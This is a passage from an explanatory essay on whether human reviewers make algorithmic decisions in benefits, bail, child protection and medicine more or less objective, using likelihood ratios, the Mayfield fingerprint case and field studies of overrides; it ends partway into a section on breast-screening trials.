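Whether human review makes a decision less impartial also depends on what information the model gives the reviewer. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows why a model that ignores gender or race can lead to a less impartial result. Suppose an officer believes that 30% of the men and 10% of the women in some category cheat, when the true figure is 20% for both. If there are equal numbers of each, a model that ignores gender reports 20%, which matches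 her overall average and gives her no reason to change either belief. Separate figures of 20% for men and 20% for women would show her that both beliefs are wrong. In an experiment where participants predicted people's scores on a maths test, those who saw gender-blind averages wrongly expected men to do better overall. This difference disappeared when participants saw separate averages for men and women. There may still be good legal or moral reasons to keep gender out of a model, but doing so doesn't guarantee an impartial decision.

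### What "objective" might mean

The objection uses "objective" in at least three senses. A procedure might give the same answer whoever carries it out, be free from anyone's personal interest, or give the correct answer. Robodebt's income averages would have been the same whoever calculated them, and no officer stood to gain from any particular debt, but many of the debts were wrong. An investigator who spots forged payslips that her colleagues miss reaches the correct answer even though they reach a different one.

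The philosopher Heather Douglas made a finer classification in *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* (2004), distinguishing eight senses of objectivity and arguing that none could be reduced to the others. "Procedural" objectivity means that changing the person who carries out a process doesn't change the result. "Detached" objectivity means that people don't substitute their wishes for evidence. None of the eight senses simply means "true", but some give us grounds to think that a result is true. In "convergent" objectivity, for example, independent methods reach the same result. A model easily achieves procedural objectivity, but to show that its flags are correct, the agency would need something else, such as payroll records that agree with them.

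The prestige of procedural objectivity needs explaining. Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison's history *Objectivity* (2007) traces a related ideal, which they call mechanical objectivity, to nineteenth-century scientists who tried to keep their own expectations out of their images. The physicist Arthur Worthington had spent years drawing the splashes of falling drops as neat and symmetrical. When he photographed them in the 1890s, he saw how irregular they were. He had been correcting the irregularities without realising it, and using a camera was a good way to prevent that.

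A camera can't determine whether a shadow on an X-ray is a tumour or a flaw in the plate. Daston and Galison describe how twentieth-century scientists increasingly relied on trained judgement, such as the ability to recognise meaningful patterns in recordings of brain activity. People learned this skill from many examples, and teachers could test whether they had learned it. An agency can't claim the same for an officer's hunch about a claimant unless it has checked that its training produces reliable hunches.

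In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter gave a more political explanation, arguing that officials turn to strict quantitative rules when outsiders distrust them. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for instance, developed more uniform methods of cost-benefit analysis after powerful opponents attacked its figures. A fixed rule can usefully restrain favouritism. But on Porter's account, an agency might adopt a score because it can't defend its officers' discretion in public, whether or not the score is more accurate.

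### Judgement before the computation starts

Defenders of review reply that the computation was never impartial. Somebody had to decide what the model should predict, which examples it should learn from, which facts to include and when to flag a case.

Kentucky's score sheet gives a defendant two points if he doesn't have a verified local address or hasn't lived in the area for the past year, but only one for a prior felony conviction. A score of 13 counts as moderate risk and 14 as high. The score sheet may have predicted misconduct quite well with these choices, but other people could have chosen differently. The legislature then decided that moderate risk was low enough for a recommendation against money bail. That decision required a judgement about how much risk the public should accept, which couldn't be derived from the score sheet.

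Setting the threshold for a flag always involves a judgement of this kind. Let *p* be the probability that a claimant has committed fraud. If an agency thinks a wrongful accusation is nine times as bad as a missed fraud, the expected harm of flagging him is 9(1 − *p*) and the expected harm of not flagging him is *p*. It should flag him only if *p* is above 0.9. If it thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. A claimant with a *p* of 0.7 would be flagged under the second policy but not the first, on the same evidence.

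People also shape the data. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) draws on several weeks of fieldwork at companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia where staff label images to train models. The researchers found that clients and managers largely imposed the categories, which staff then tended to treat as natural or purely technical. Earlier research had focused mainly on the labellers' own biases. A fraud model might similarly learn from old cases that officers labelled as fraud. If those officers were quicker to infer intent when a claimant was foreign, the model may learn the same bias and apply it very consistently.

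### Equally accurate models, different answers

People who agree on the target and the data can still build models that treat the same person differently. This is called predictive multiplicity. Two models that each classify about 900 of 1,000 files correctly can disagree on as many as 200 if they make their mistakes on different files. Overall accuracy gives the agency no reason to prefer either model, but the agency's choice could determine whether it investigates a particular claimant.

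Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, measured how much a model's predictions depend on the years of data used to train it. They trained models to predict people's incomes from US census data, using either 2017 alone or 2014 to 2017, and tested both on people from 2018. In the four largest states, the two versions had similar accuracy, but their predictions differed by at least 10% for about 10% of people. Many of these differences in score might not have changed a decision.

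Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun looked directly at changed classifications in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020), using records of American defendants to predict reoffending. They found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave a different prediction for more than 17% of the people. Across all the simple models they tested that came this close to the best, 44% of people would have received a different prediction from at least one.

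Everyone gets the same answer, but only from the model that the agency happened to choose. Another competent team could have given the agency a different model. An insurance company has a similar problem when it sends a case to one underwriter instead of another, except that the agency makes its arbitrary choice once and applies it to everyone.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, uses a distinction by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman to explain why consistency isn't enough. A decision can be arbitrary because people apply the rules inconsistently, or because there is no good reason for the rules. A coach who always chooses runners by the colour of their trainers is consistent, but has no good reason for the rule. Automation reduces inconsistency, but it can make a bad rule harder to depart from. In one case the chapter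 describes, an assessor using software to evaluate a man's need for home care recorded no problems in the field for foot problems because he was an amputee.

### Is there a true risk to find?

Höltgen and Williamson reject the idea that each person has a real risk that the model approaches and an officer moves away from by overriding it. They cite Austria's public employment service, which defended a model for allocating job training by claiming that its predictions followed people's "real chances on the labour market".

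Suppose a bank has records of only three people with exactly the same favourable profile, including a very high income, and two of them defaulted. It would be odd to conclude that the true probability of default for such people is two-thirds, and foolish to refuse them loans on that basis. The bank could use a broader group, but the figure would then depend on which group it chose, as the fraud model's success rate did for the seasonal fruit picker. Höltgen and Williamson therefore hold that modellers construct probabilities for a purpose, so they have to defend their choices and can't just say that they are approximating the truth.

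Some predictions are still better than others. A bank can count how many of its borrowers default, and Höltgen and Williamson prove that a large enough sample is usually a good guide to a model's error rate, even without assuming that true probabilities exist. Their argument also creates a problem for defenders of review, because if there is no true risk, an officer can't justify an override by claiming to have seen a defendant's true risk.

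It is also much less relevant to claims about the past. The agency's claim that a fruit picker hid his earnings is true or false whichever group he belongs to, even though the model's probability may depend on the group. His payslips could settle most of the question, so an override based on them is much easier to defend as objective than one based on a feeling about his future.

### Does one arbitrary choice excuse another?

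Designers' subjective choices don't justify letting officers add their own. If the threshold for a flag is questionable, a tired reviewer who applies a different questionable threshold makes things worse. The designers' choices at least apply to everyone in the same way, and critics can test them all at once. It would be much harder to discover that one of 300 officers is unusually harsh on the self-employed.

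What the reply does establish is that the model's output isn't a neutral baseline that any change must distort. Whether an override improves on the output depends on its effect, including how much noise it adds. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use a standard formula from statistics in which the average squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. Suppose a model that doesn't account for seasonal work overstates every fruit picker's earnings by £500. Officers who ask for payslips are right on average, but their estimates vary with a standard deviation of £300. The average squared error is 250,000 for the model and 90,000 for the officers, so the noisy human process is better. If their estimates varied by £600, it would be 360,000, and the agency would do better with the biased model. (Better still, it could fix the model.)

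Another option is to let people change the computation instead of the result, as the UNSW experiment did. When managers could adjust the weights that the algorithm gave to different kinds of customer feedback, 63% used it even when it recommended a low rating. Letting them adjust the final rating made no difference. But UNSW Business School reports this as a way to get managers to use the algorithm. If every manager chooses her own weights, employees no longer face the same standard, which would bring back the original complaint in a less visible form. An agency could avoid this by having staff debate the weights and then using the same ones for everyone.

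### Criticism under shared standards

The philosopher Helen Longino thought this sort of argument makes science objective. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she accepted that scientists' background assumptions and values affect how they interpret evidence. An individual can't reliably notice her own assumptions, since they seem obvious to her, but other people can. Longino therefore treated communities as more or less objective depending on how well they expose their beliefs to criticism.

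Longino gave four conditions. The community needs recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences. Its members must share some standards that critics can appeal to. The community's beliefs must change in response to criticism. And members must share intellectual authority equally enough that a view doesn't win merely because powerful people hold it. She later qualified the last condition to allow for differences in expertise.

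An officer who reviews flags alone meets these conditions poorly, because she can criticise the model but nobody criticises her. If she keeps clearing fruit pickers because their wages are seasonal, and nobody changes the model or asks whether she is right, the agency hasn't responded to her criticism. She may also be a junior employee who would have to explain disagreeing with an expensive system but not agreeing with it. Her overrides could be excellent, but on Longino's account they contribute to the objectivity of the agency's beliefs only when other people can challenge them and learn from them.

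This doesn't require a meeting about every file. The officers could discuss whether seasonal wages generally explain a certain kind of flag, let the model's developers and some fruit pickers respond, and then all follow the conclusion. Recorded reasons would give them something to discuss. Whether those reasons really motivated the officer also matters less than the case of P.S. suggests. If she writes that the wages belong to another man with the same name, her colleagues can check that against the records, even if she started looking only because she liked the claimant.

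One problem for Longino is that a community can meet her conditions and still be wrong. Officers and developers might argue for months and agree on a mistaken view of seasonal work because none of them has good payroll data. Criticism makes it more likely that somebody will notice a mistake, but it can't replace the data.

### Which variation counts against a finding

Suppose 100 officers would each review the same file, and 60 would confirm that the claimant committed fraud while 40 would clear him. Whatever he did, at least 40 of them are wrong. If the agency assigns the file to one officer at random, the chance of a mistaken finding is therefore at least 40%, and her signature can't do much to justify the finding. This kind of noise counts against a finding. An agency can estimate the noise by having several officers independently review the same sample of files, though agreement wouldn't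 prove that they were right.

Other disagreements are less damaging. If one officer has obtained the payslips and another hasn't, their different answers reflect different evidence, and the agency should prefer the answer of the officer who has them. Two officers might also agree that fraud is 80% likely, but one is willing to accuse someone at 75% and the other wants 90%. This is unfair to claimants, who should all face the same standard, but it gives no reason to doubt the 80% estimate. Similarly, if Virginia's judges spared young defendants because they thought them less blameworthy, they weren't disputing the prediction that those defendants would reoffend.

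Overrides that favour one group cast doubt on the agency's findings about everyone else. If officers readily follow up white claimants' explanations but not Black claimants', the flags they confirm against Black claimants have been checked less thoroughly, and more of them are likely to be wrong. An agency that knows this has a reason to reopen those cases, even if each officer sincerely believes she treated everyone the same.

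## When a reviewer's agreement counts as evidence

The weight an officer's confirmation adds to the case against a claimant depends on how often she confirms correct flags and how often she confirms wrong ones.

### The odds before and after review

Suppose a model flags *T* claimants who committed fraud and *F* who didn't, so the odds that a flag is correct are *T* to *F*. An officer then confirms a share *h* of the correct flags and a share *f* of the incorrect ones. That leaves *hT* correct flags and *fF* incorrect ones. The odds that a confirmed flag is correct are therefore *hT*/*fF*, which equals (*T*/*F*) × (*h*/*f*). In words:

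odds after confirmation = odds before review × likelihood ratio of the review

The likelihood ratio, *h*/*f*, is how many times more often she confirms correct flags than incorrect ones. (The formula is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, written with odds.)

In a hypothetical example, an agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its model flags 180 of the fraudulent claims and 490 of the honest ones. The model catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags only 5% of honest claims, but just 27% of its flags (180 of 670) are correct. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones 49 to 1, so the 5% that are wrongly flagged make up most of the flags.

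Three officers with different habits would leave the agency with very different lists:

| Officer | Correct flags she confirms | Incorrect flags she confirms | Likelihood ratio | Confirmed flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 162 of 260 (62%) |
| Hurried | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 171 of 563 (30%) |
| Indifferent | 98% | 98% | 1 | 176 of 657 (27%) |

The careful officer more than doubles the share of flags that are correct, but she also clears 18 people who committed fraud. The indifferent officer's signature adds no evidence that a flag is correct, so her review isn't an epistemic condition by the removal test.

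Her record could still look respectable, because she rejects about 13 flags and is right about roughly ten of them. But 73% of all the flags were wrong, so she would have done as well by picking 13 at random. The hurried officer rejects 107 flags, 98 of them rightly, which makes the agency's records more accurate. Yet she lets through 392 wrong flags, so a flag she has confirmed is still more likely to be wrong than right. An agency that looked only at how often its officers' overrides were correct would miss this.

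Even the careful officer's confirmation makes fraud only 62% likely, which would be far too low for an agency that wants to be more than 90% sure before it accuses anyone. She could raise her ratio by confirming only the flags that come with a signed confession, but then she would miss most of the 180 frauds.

None of the three officers can recover the 20 frauds that the model missed, because those are among the 9,330 claims that nobody reviews. Reviewing only the flagged claims can only remove claims from the list. With the careful officer, the agency catches 162 of the 200 frauds.

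### Errors that do not follow the model's

The two rates in an officer's ratio have to come from flagged claims. The honest claimants in that group are unusual because the model flagged them for looking like frauds, so the officer's general skill at spotting fraud doesn't determine her ratio.

Suppose an officer working through all 10,000 claims on her own would suspect 90% of the frauds and 5% of the honest claimants, like the model. If her mistakes had nothing to do with the model's, she would confirm 162 of the correct flags and about 25 of the incorrect ones. Her ratio would be 18, and 87% of the flags she confirmed would be correct, so her agreement would be strong evidence. But if she relied on the same wage records as the model and read them in the same way, she would suspect the same 670 people and confirm every flag. Her ratio would then be 1, and her agreement would be no evidence,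 even though she would be just as accurate.

The reviewer can most obviously avoid the model's mistakes by using information it lacked, such as a payroll record or a fact like the broken leg in Meehl's example. She might also make different mistakes with the same records because she knows about seasonal work, which the model doesn't account for. But in that case a better model could do the same job.

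If a second officer is as good as the careful officer and their mistakes are independent, the agency can multiply the odds by 4.5 again, and 88% of the flags that both confirm will be correct. If she just follows her colleague, the figure stays at 62%. The agency has to measure her ratio among flags that the first officer has already confirmed, where the only wrong flags are ones that a careful officer missed.

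### Four examiners and one fingerprint

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators, and the FBI matched it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. He spent two weeks in jail before the Spanish police traced the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), four examiners had wrongly agreed that the print was Mayfield's.

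The FBI's computer system had searched a file of prints from criminal arrests and returned 20 candidates, with Mayfield fourth. (Police had arrested him as a teenager on a charge that was later dropped.) An FBI examiner compared his print with the one from Madrid and declared a match. A second examiner verified the match, and the head of their unit agreed. After Mayfield's arrest, the court appointed an independent expert, who also agreed.

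The four examiners' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because their mistakes weren't independent. If they had been, and each examiner had a 2% chance of confirming a false match, all four would confirm it only about once in six million times.

One reason is that Mayfield became a candidate through a computer search of more than 47 million people's prints for the closest resemblance. Daoud's prints weren't in the FBI's databases, so the search could return only people who hadn't left the print, including one whose own print was unusually similar. FBI examiners later identified Daoud using ten of the same features they had used to identify Mayfield. An examiner who almost never confuses two randomly chosen prints may often confuse two that a computer has selected for their similarity, just as an officer may struggle with honest claimants whose records look fraudulent.

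After finding some real similarities, the first examiner began reasoning backwards from Mayfield's print and seeing its features in unclear parts of the print from Madrid, which made the two prints seem even more alike. The head of the unit accepted these extra features without enough scepticism, so in agreeing he partly repeated his colleague's mistake.

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found no compelling evidence that the verification procedure had caused the error, although the verifier knew that a colleague had already declared a match. But the verifier declined an interview and hadn't documented his reasoning. The court's expert, who had no colleague to contradict, had also reached the same conclusion. The office still recommended blind verification. Even without pressure to agree, a reviewer's errors aren't independent if he is looking at the same two confusing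 prints.

Two other FBI examiners looked at the prints informally and noticed differences. One decided that he didn't have time to finish such a difficult comparison. The other was concerned that the upper left part of the Madrid print didn't match Mayfield's, but he may have mentioned this only in passing. On 13 April, more than three weeks before the arrest, the FBI learned that the Spanish laboratory's comparison was negative. Two days later the FBI's examiners repeated that they were "absolutely confident", without having found out why the Spanish laboratory disagreed. A count of the formal confirmations would leave all of this out.

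### Testing for information the model lacks

It can be hard to tell whether reviewers have information that a model lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a statistical test for this in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. Let *X* be the inputs available to an algorithm, *Y* the outcome and *Ŷ* the expert's prediction. The null hypothesis is that *Y* and *Ŷ* are independent given *X*, so among cases with identical inputs, the expert's prediction doesn't help predict the outcome. For a reviewer who confirms or rejects flags, this means that her likelihood ratio is 1 within every group of cases with identical inputs.

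If the data contradict the hypothesis, the expert is using information that no algorithm could extract from those inputs. The test can't detect whether she reads the inputs better than the current model does, as the officer who knows about seasonal work might.

Comparing the expert's accuracy with the algorithm's wouldn't settle the matter. Alur and colleagues imagine an outcome that is the sum of two quantities plus random noise. The algorithm is given only one of the quantities but makes excellent use of it. The expert sees both, but she is erratic and notices only whether each is positive or negative. She may be much less accurate than the algorithm, yet her predictions still contain information about the quantity the algorithm lacks.

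The test has four steps.

1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two predictions.
3. Count the errors in the resulting data, then repeat the coin tosses many times, starting from the original data.
4. Work out how often the shuffled data contain fewer errors than the expert really made, splitting ties at random.

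If the expert had only the inputs to go on, the swaps would improve her predictions about as often as they worsened them. If the swaps nearly always make her predictions worse, she must have been telling apart cases that the algorithm could not.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Hospitals often assess these patients using the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which is based on nine characteristics, including pulse and blood pressure. The doctors admitted 86% of the patients, though only about 42% turned out to need urgent treatment or had another bad outcome. Their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting only the patients who scored above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and missed hardly any more of those who needed to be in hospital.

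The test nevertheless found that the doctors had useful information that wasn't in the score. In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical scores on all nine characteristics, swapping the doctors' decisions would have added an error in 42 pairs and removed an error in only 2. It would have made no difference in the other 956, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. A result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. This may be because doctors can ask whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but aren't part of the score.

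The doctors' decisions might, however, have helped to cause the outcomes they seemed to predict. One of the bad outcomes was an urgent procedure in hospital, which is much more likely for a patient whom a doctor has admitted. Alur and colleagues think this is much less of a problem here because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on the procedure, and because they could see which discharged patients came back. But they accept that their method doesn't deal with decisions that affect the outcome.

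This problem is sharper in *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), which adapts the test to college advisers by checking whether their actions are independent of students' later results, given the college's administrative data. If they aren't, the advisers may have used information missing from the data to choose whom to help. But advice is supposed to change students' results, so the link could also mean that the advice worked.

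Identical pairs also become scarce as the number of inputs grows. Even with nine inputs, a sample of 2,893 of the emergency patients fell into 669 groups, most of them tiny. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, therefore looked for larger groups that no feasible model could usefully divide further. They call a group *S* indistinguishable for a class of models if, for every model *f* in the class,

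|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y*)| ≤ *α* within *S*

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, and *α* is a small number. They prove that if yes-or-no models of the chosen class could account for what the experts know, the covariance between the experts' predictions and the outcomes would be at most √(*α*/2) in every group. A larger covariance shows that the experts are contributing something else.

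For the emergency patients, Alur and colleagues used decision trees with at most three successive splits, which gave seven groups. The doctors' decisions were still informative within these groups. But when they added those decisions to the predictions for 724 other patients, the average squared error fell only from 0.144 to 0.136, which wasn't statistically significant. So reviewers can have information that the model lacks and still improve its predictions very little on average.

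The doctors' knowledge may be more useful in some groups than in others. If the hospital consulted doctors about just one of the seven groups and used a fixed rule for the rest, it would automate 86% of the decisions. It would admit 54% of the patients who didn't need to be there, compared with 77% when the doctors decide. But it would admit only 97.4% of those who did, below the 99% minimum in clinical guidelines.

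A benefits agency could run the same test on pairs of claimants with identical records, where officers had confirmed one flag and cleared the other. It would need to find out independently who had committed fraud. If its database recorded fraud whenever an officer confirmed a flag, the officers would pass with a perfect score.

### What a correct flag means

The likelihood ratio also depends on which claim the flag is meant to support. Suppose an officer checks that the wage records belong to the claimant and that the amounts are right. She may be very good at telling real discrepancies from clerical mistakes. But if she confirms every real discrepancy, she will confirm claimants who lied as often as those who misread the form, so among people with real discrepancies, her likelihood ratio for the claim that someone lied is 1.

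*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) argues that institutions must justify the meaning they give to an output as well as its accuracy. For example, an employer might use a model to predict how long applicants will stay in a job, read a forecast of early departure as a sign of poor diligence, and reject the applicant. Even accurate forecasts wouldn't measure diligence, because people also leave jobs over bad working conditions or better offers elsewhere.

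Validity here has three parts. Construct validity means that the output measures what the institution claims it measures. Internal validity means that the evidence supports the asserted relationship in the setting where researchers studied it. A pattern lacks internal validity if, for example, it results from which claimants officers chose to investigate. External validity means that the evidence also applies to the people and circumstances for which the institution uses the model. An employer that tested its model only on people it had hired, for instance, doesn't know how well the model works for the kinds of applicants it used to reject.

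More data of the same kind may never settle what an output means. Let *o* stand for everything the agency records and *z* for something it can't observe, such as whether a claimant meant to deceive. Any account of how the two are related has the form

*p*(*o*, *z*) = *p*(*o*) × *q*(*z* | *o*)

where *p*(*o*) is how often each kind of record occurs and *q*(*z* | *o*) is the chance of each intention given the record. Adding up over all the possible intentions gives *p*(*o*) again, whatever *q* is. The records are therefore equally compatible with every choice of *q*, and statisticians call the intention non-identifiable.

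If 500 claimants declared less than their employers paid them, 400 may have lied and 100 misread the form, or the other way round. The agency would see the same 500 discrepancies in either case. Collecting ten times as many records would give it 5,000 discrepancies but wouldn't show which explanation was right. Epidemiologists face the same problem when 1,000 recorded cases of a disease could mean 2,000 infections with half detected, or 10,000 with a tenth detected.

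The agency needs a different kind of evidence, or an assumption that it can defend. It could give a random half of claimants a clearer form. If most of the discrepancies disappeared in that half, misunderstanding would be the better explanation for them. Domain knowledge also helps. Suppose the form asks for take-home pay and the tax office records pay before tax. Someone who knew this would expect honest people to have discrepancies, and would check whether the gaps were about the size of the tax deducted. Fitting the model to the data would not reveal what the form had asked, even if the data included all of these figures.

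### Variables the model leaves out

Domain experts may also notice that a model has left something out. Mukundan and colleagues use the example of a university that predicts students' performance (*Y*) from their test scores (*X*₁). Suppose performance also depends on the quality of their earlier schooling (*X*₂). Let *β*₁ and *β*₂ be the weights that the scores and the schooling would have in a model with both, and *b*₁ the weight of the scores when the university leaves schooling out. For a linear model,

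*b*₁ − *β*₁ = *β*₂ × Cov(*X*₁, *X*₂) / Var(*X*₁)

where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. With invented figures, if *β*₁ is 0.3, *β*₂ is 0.4 and the fraction at the end is 0.5, then *b*₁ is 0.5. Two-fifths of the weight that the university attaches to test scores really reflects the schools that high scorers went to.

The university's forecasts may still be quite good. The mistake is to treat a low score as a sign that an applicant has little capacity to learn, when it may reflect few chances to prepare. An admissions officer who knows the applicant's school could accept the forecast and reject that interpretation. The officer could also explain the problem once to everyone who uses the scores, so applying this kind of domain knowledge doesn't always require someone to review each applicant.

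Adding more variables doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose the agency investigates people only if they have a discrepancy in their records or somebody has reported them. Anyone investigated without a discrepancy must then have been reported, so discrepancies and reports will seem negatively related among the people investigated, even if they are unrelated among claimants in general. More indicators can also mislead. An employee's ratings, bonuses and references may all agree because they come from the same manager, much as the examiners in the Mayfield case agreed because they were looking at the same prints.

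Sometimes the meaning of an output is fairly well established. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of detecting diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Doctors have defined the disease clinically, its signs are visible in the photographs, and a 2016 study found that a model's results closely matched the judgements of ophthalmologists. Hospitals would still have to check that the model works with their own cameras and patients. But there are no competing accounts of what it detects like the two accounts of the 500 claimants.

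An institution can sometimes act before it settles what the evidence means. If someone received too much money, the agency may be entitled to ask for it back whether she lied or misread the form. But it can't prosecute her for fraud on the same evidence, because prosecution would be justified only if she lied.

Human judgement needs validating as well. Mukundan and colleagues point out that an employer who replaces a score with interviews still has to show what the interviews measure. Honest people also get nervous when an agency accuses them of fraud, so an officer could mistake a claimant's stammer on the phone for a sign of lying. She wouldn't learn which claimants were lying just by listening to another thousand nervous ones.

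## Can reviewers tell when the model is wrong?

A reviewer can be good at noticing a model's mistakes and still make an agency's results worse. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 files right, and an officer reverses 30 of the 100 wrong results and 45 of the 900 correct ones. Her reversal rate is six times as high for wrong results as for correct ones, but the agency ends up with 885 correct results instead of 900 because there were so many more correct results for her to reverse. By contrast, the indifferent officer who rejected flags at random improved the agency's records, because most of the flags were wrong.

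Some studies of reviewers compare the accuracy of the model alone with that of the model and the reviewer together. Others examine whether reviewers override wrong outputs more often than correct ones, and few studies do both.

### A faulty score in child protection

The most encouraging field study was possible only because of a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began showing a risk score to the screeners who answer its child-welfare hotline and decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation. The score ran from 1 to 20 and came from two models, which used government records to predict whether the hotline would get another call about a child and whether the authorities would remove the child from home. If the score for removal reached 18, the system labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and a screener who disagreed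 needed a supervisor's approval to override the label.

The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so screeners had sometimes seen miscalculated scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores screeners had seen and the decisions they had made.

Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent almost 60% of those that should have scored higher for investigation, but only around 30% of the rest. Cases that should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score the screener saw, even when the displayed score for removal was more than 12 points too low. Screeners sent 71% of these cases for investigation, up from 58% of similar cases before the county introduced the tool, so they weren't simply ignoring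 it.

Screeners were worse at overriding scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label and 57% of cases given that label by mistake. The 66% includes the mistaken labels, so the rate for correct labels must have been somewhat higher. The likelihood ratio of their review was therefore between 1.16 and 1.75, so their agreement with a mandatory label was fairly weak evidence that the label was correct.

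In this study, an "error" is a difference between the displayed score and the one the models should have given, so a screener could agree with a correctly calculated score and both could be wrong about the child. De-Arteaga and colleagues also have some evidence about the families themselves. Among investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of the families whose scores had been too low were accepted for services by social workers, compared with 15% of the others. There is no such evidence for families whose cases the screeners turned away, because nobody visited them.

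The screeners could still find the correct information in the county's database, so everything they needed to know was also available to a computer. An automatic check for implausible zeros might have found the same fault, but nobody had built one, and the screeners limited the damage without knowing there was a fault. They also handled low-scoring calls, so they could catch cases the models had missed. A fraud officer who sees only flagged claims can't catch the ones a model misses.

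The study provides much less evidence about average accuracy. Screeners investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the tool arrived, and the share of investigations that led to new services rose from 18% to 21%. These figures compare screeners who had the tool with screeners who didn't, and nobody tested letting the tool decide by itself.

### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares judges' decisions with an algorithm's in a large American city. The algorithm recommends whether to release or detain defendants before trial, and judges often overrule it. By law, the judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, such as missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime.

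A judge who releases fewer people will usually see less misconduct, however well she predicts who will misbehave. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. The misconduct rate among the people she released would then differ from the algorithm's only if she was better or worse at predicting misconduct, not if she overruled it simply because she was more lenient.

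Judges' decisions are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Economists call this a selection problem, because the decision determines whether anyone learns if it was right. Angelova and colleagues got around it by relying on cases being assigned to judges more or less at random, so that all the judges saw similar defendants.

Suppose a judge releases 70% of defendants, and 16% of those she releases misbehave. The algorithm would have released the 70% with the lowest risk scores, some of whom she detained. Some other judges released 80% of that low-scoring group, and 12% of those they released misbehaved. Others released 90% of it, and 13% misbehaved. Extending the trend to the whole group gives an estimate of 14%. On these invented figures, the judge's overrides raised the misconduct rate from 14% to 16%.

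In the real data, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overruled it at random. Roughly a fifth did better than random but still made the results worse, like the officer who ended up with 885 correct files. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm.

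The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but they weren't more experienced than the others, and they overruled the algorithm about as often, for defendants who looked much the same on paper. To find out whether the better judges were using information the algorithm lacked, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that imitated the judges' decisions using only the recorded data. The better judges outperformed the imitation, so something outside the records was helping them. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, which suggests that the other things they considered made them less consistent.

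A survey gives some idea of what that might have been. The better judges said they put far more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources when deciding whether to require money bail, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to start detaining low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

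The evidence that some judges beat the algorithm comes from about six people, 10% of the 62 judges in *Man and machine*. The estimates also depend on extending a trend to defendants whom judges rarely released, although other ways of doing this gave similar results. The comparison holds the release rate fixed, so it doesn't test whether that rate was right. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a randomized trial of another pretrial score, found signs in preliminary data that the score's recommendations were harsher than necessary. A judge who overruled them to release more people might have been right, even if misconduct rose slightly.

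Other professionals have similar records. Angelova and colleagues cite research on firms that tested job applicants, where the managers who most often overruled the test made worse hires. In another study, when doctors departed from the guidelines for an irregular heartbeat, they usually had no measurable justification.

### Planners who adjust sales forecasts

Business forecasting avoids the selection problem because the company learns how much it sold whether or not anyone changed the forecast. In *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues (2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Software produced each forecast, and planners could then adjust it.

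In three of the four companies, planners' adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Planners were much less successful when they raised a forecast than when they lowered it, which suggests they were too optimistic.

A planner who has heard that a supermarket is about to run a promotion has good reason to change the forecast a lot, whereas a small change may be little more than tinkering. If so, the size of an override roughly indicates whether the planner had real information. But the software in the study relied mainly on past sales. Planners would have less to add to a modern system that already includes the promotion calendar, and raising its forecast because of a promotion would count the promotion twice.

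### Radiologists and mammograms

Trials in breast screening have been much larger, and their results are good. In Sweden's MASAI trial, about 53,000 women had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For another 53,000, an AI system first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read those scored as low or intermediate risk, and two read those scored as high risk. The system also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists made the final decision.

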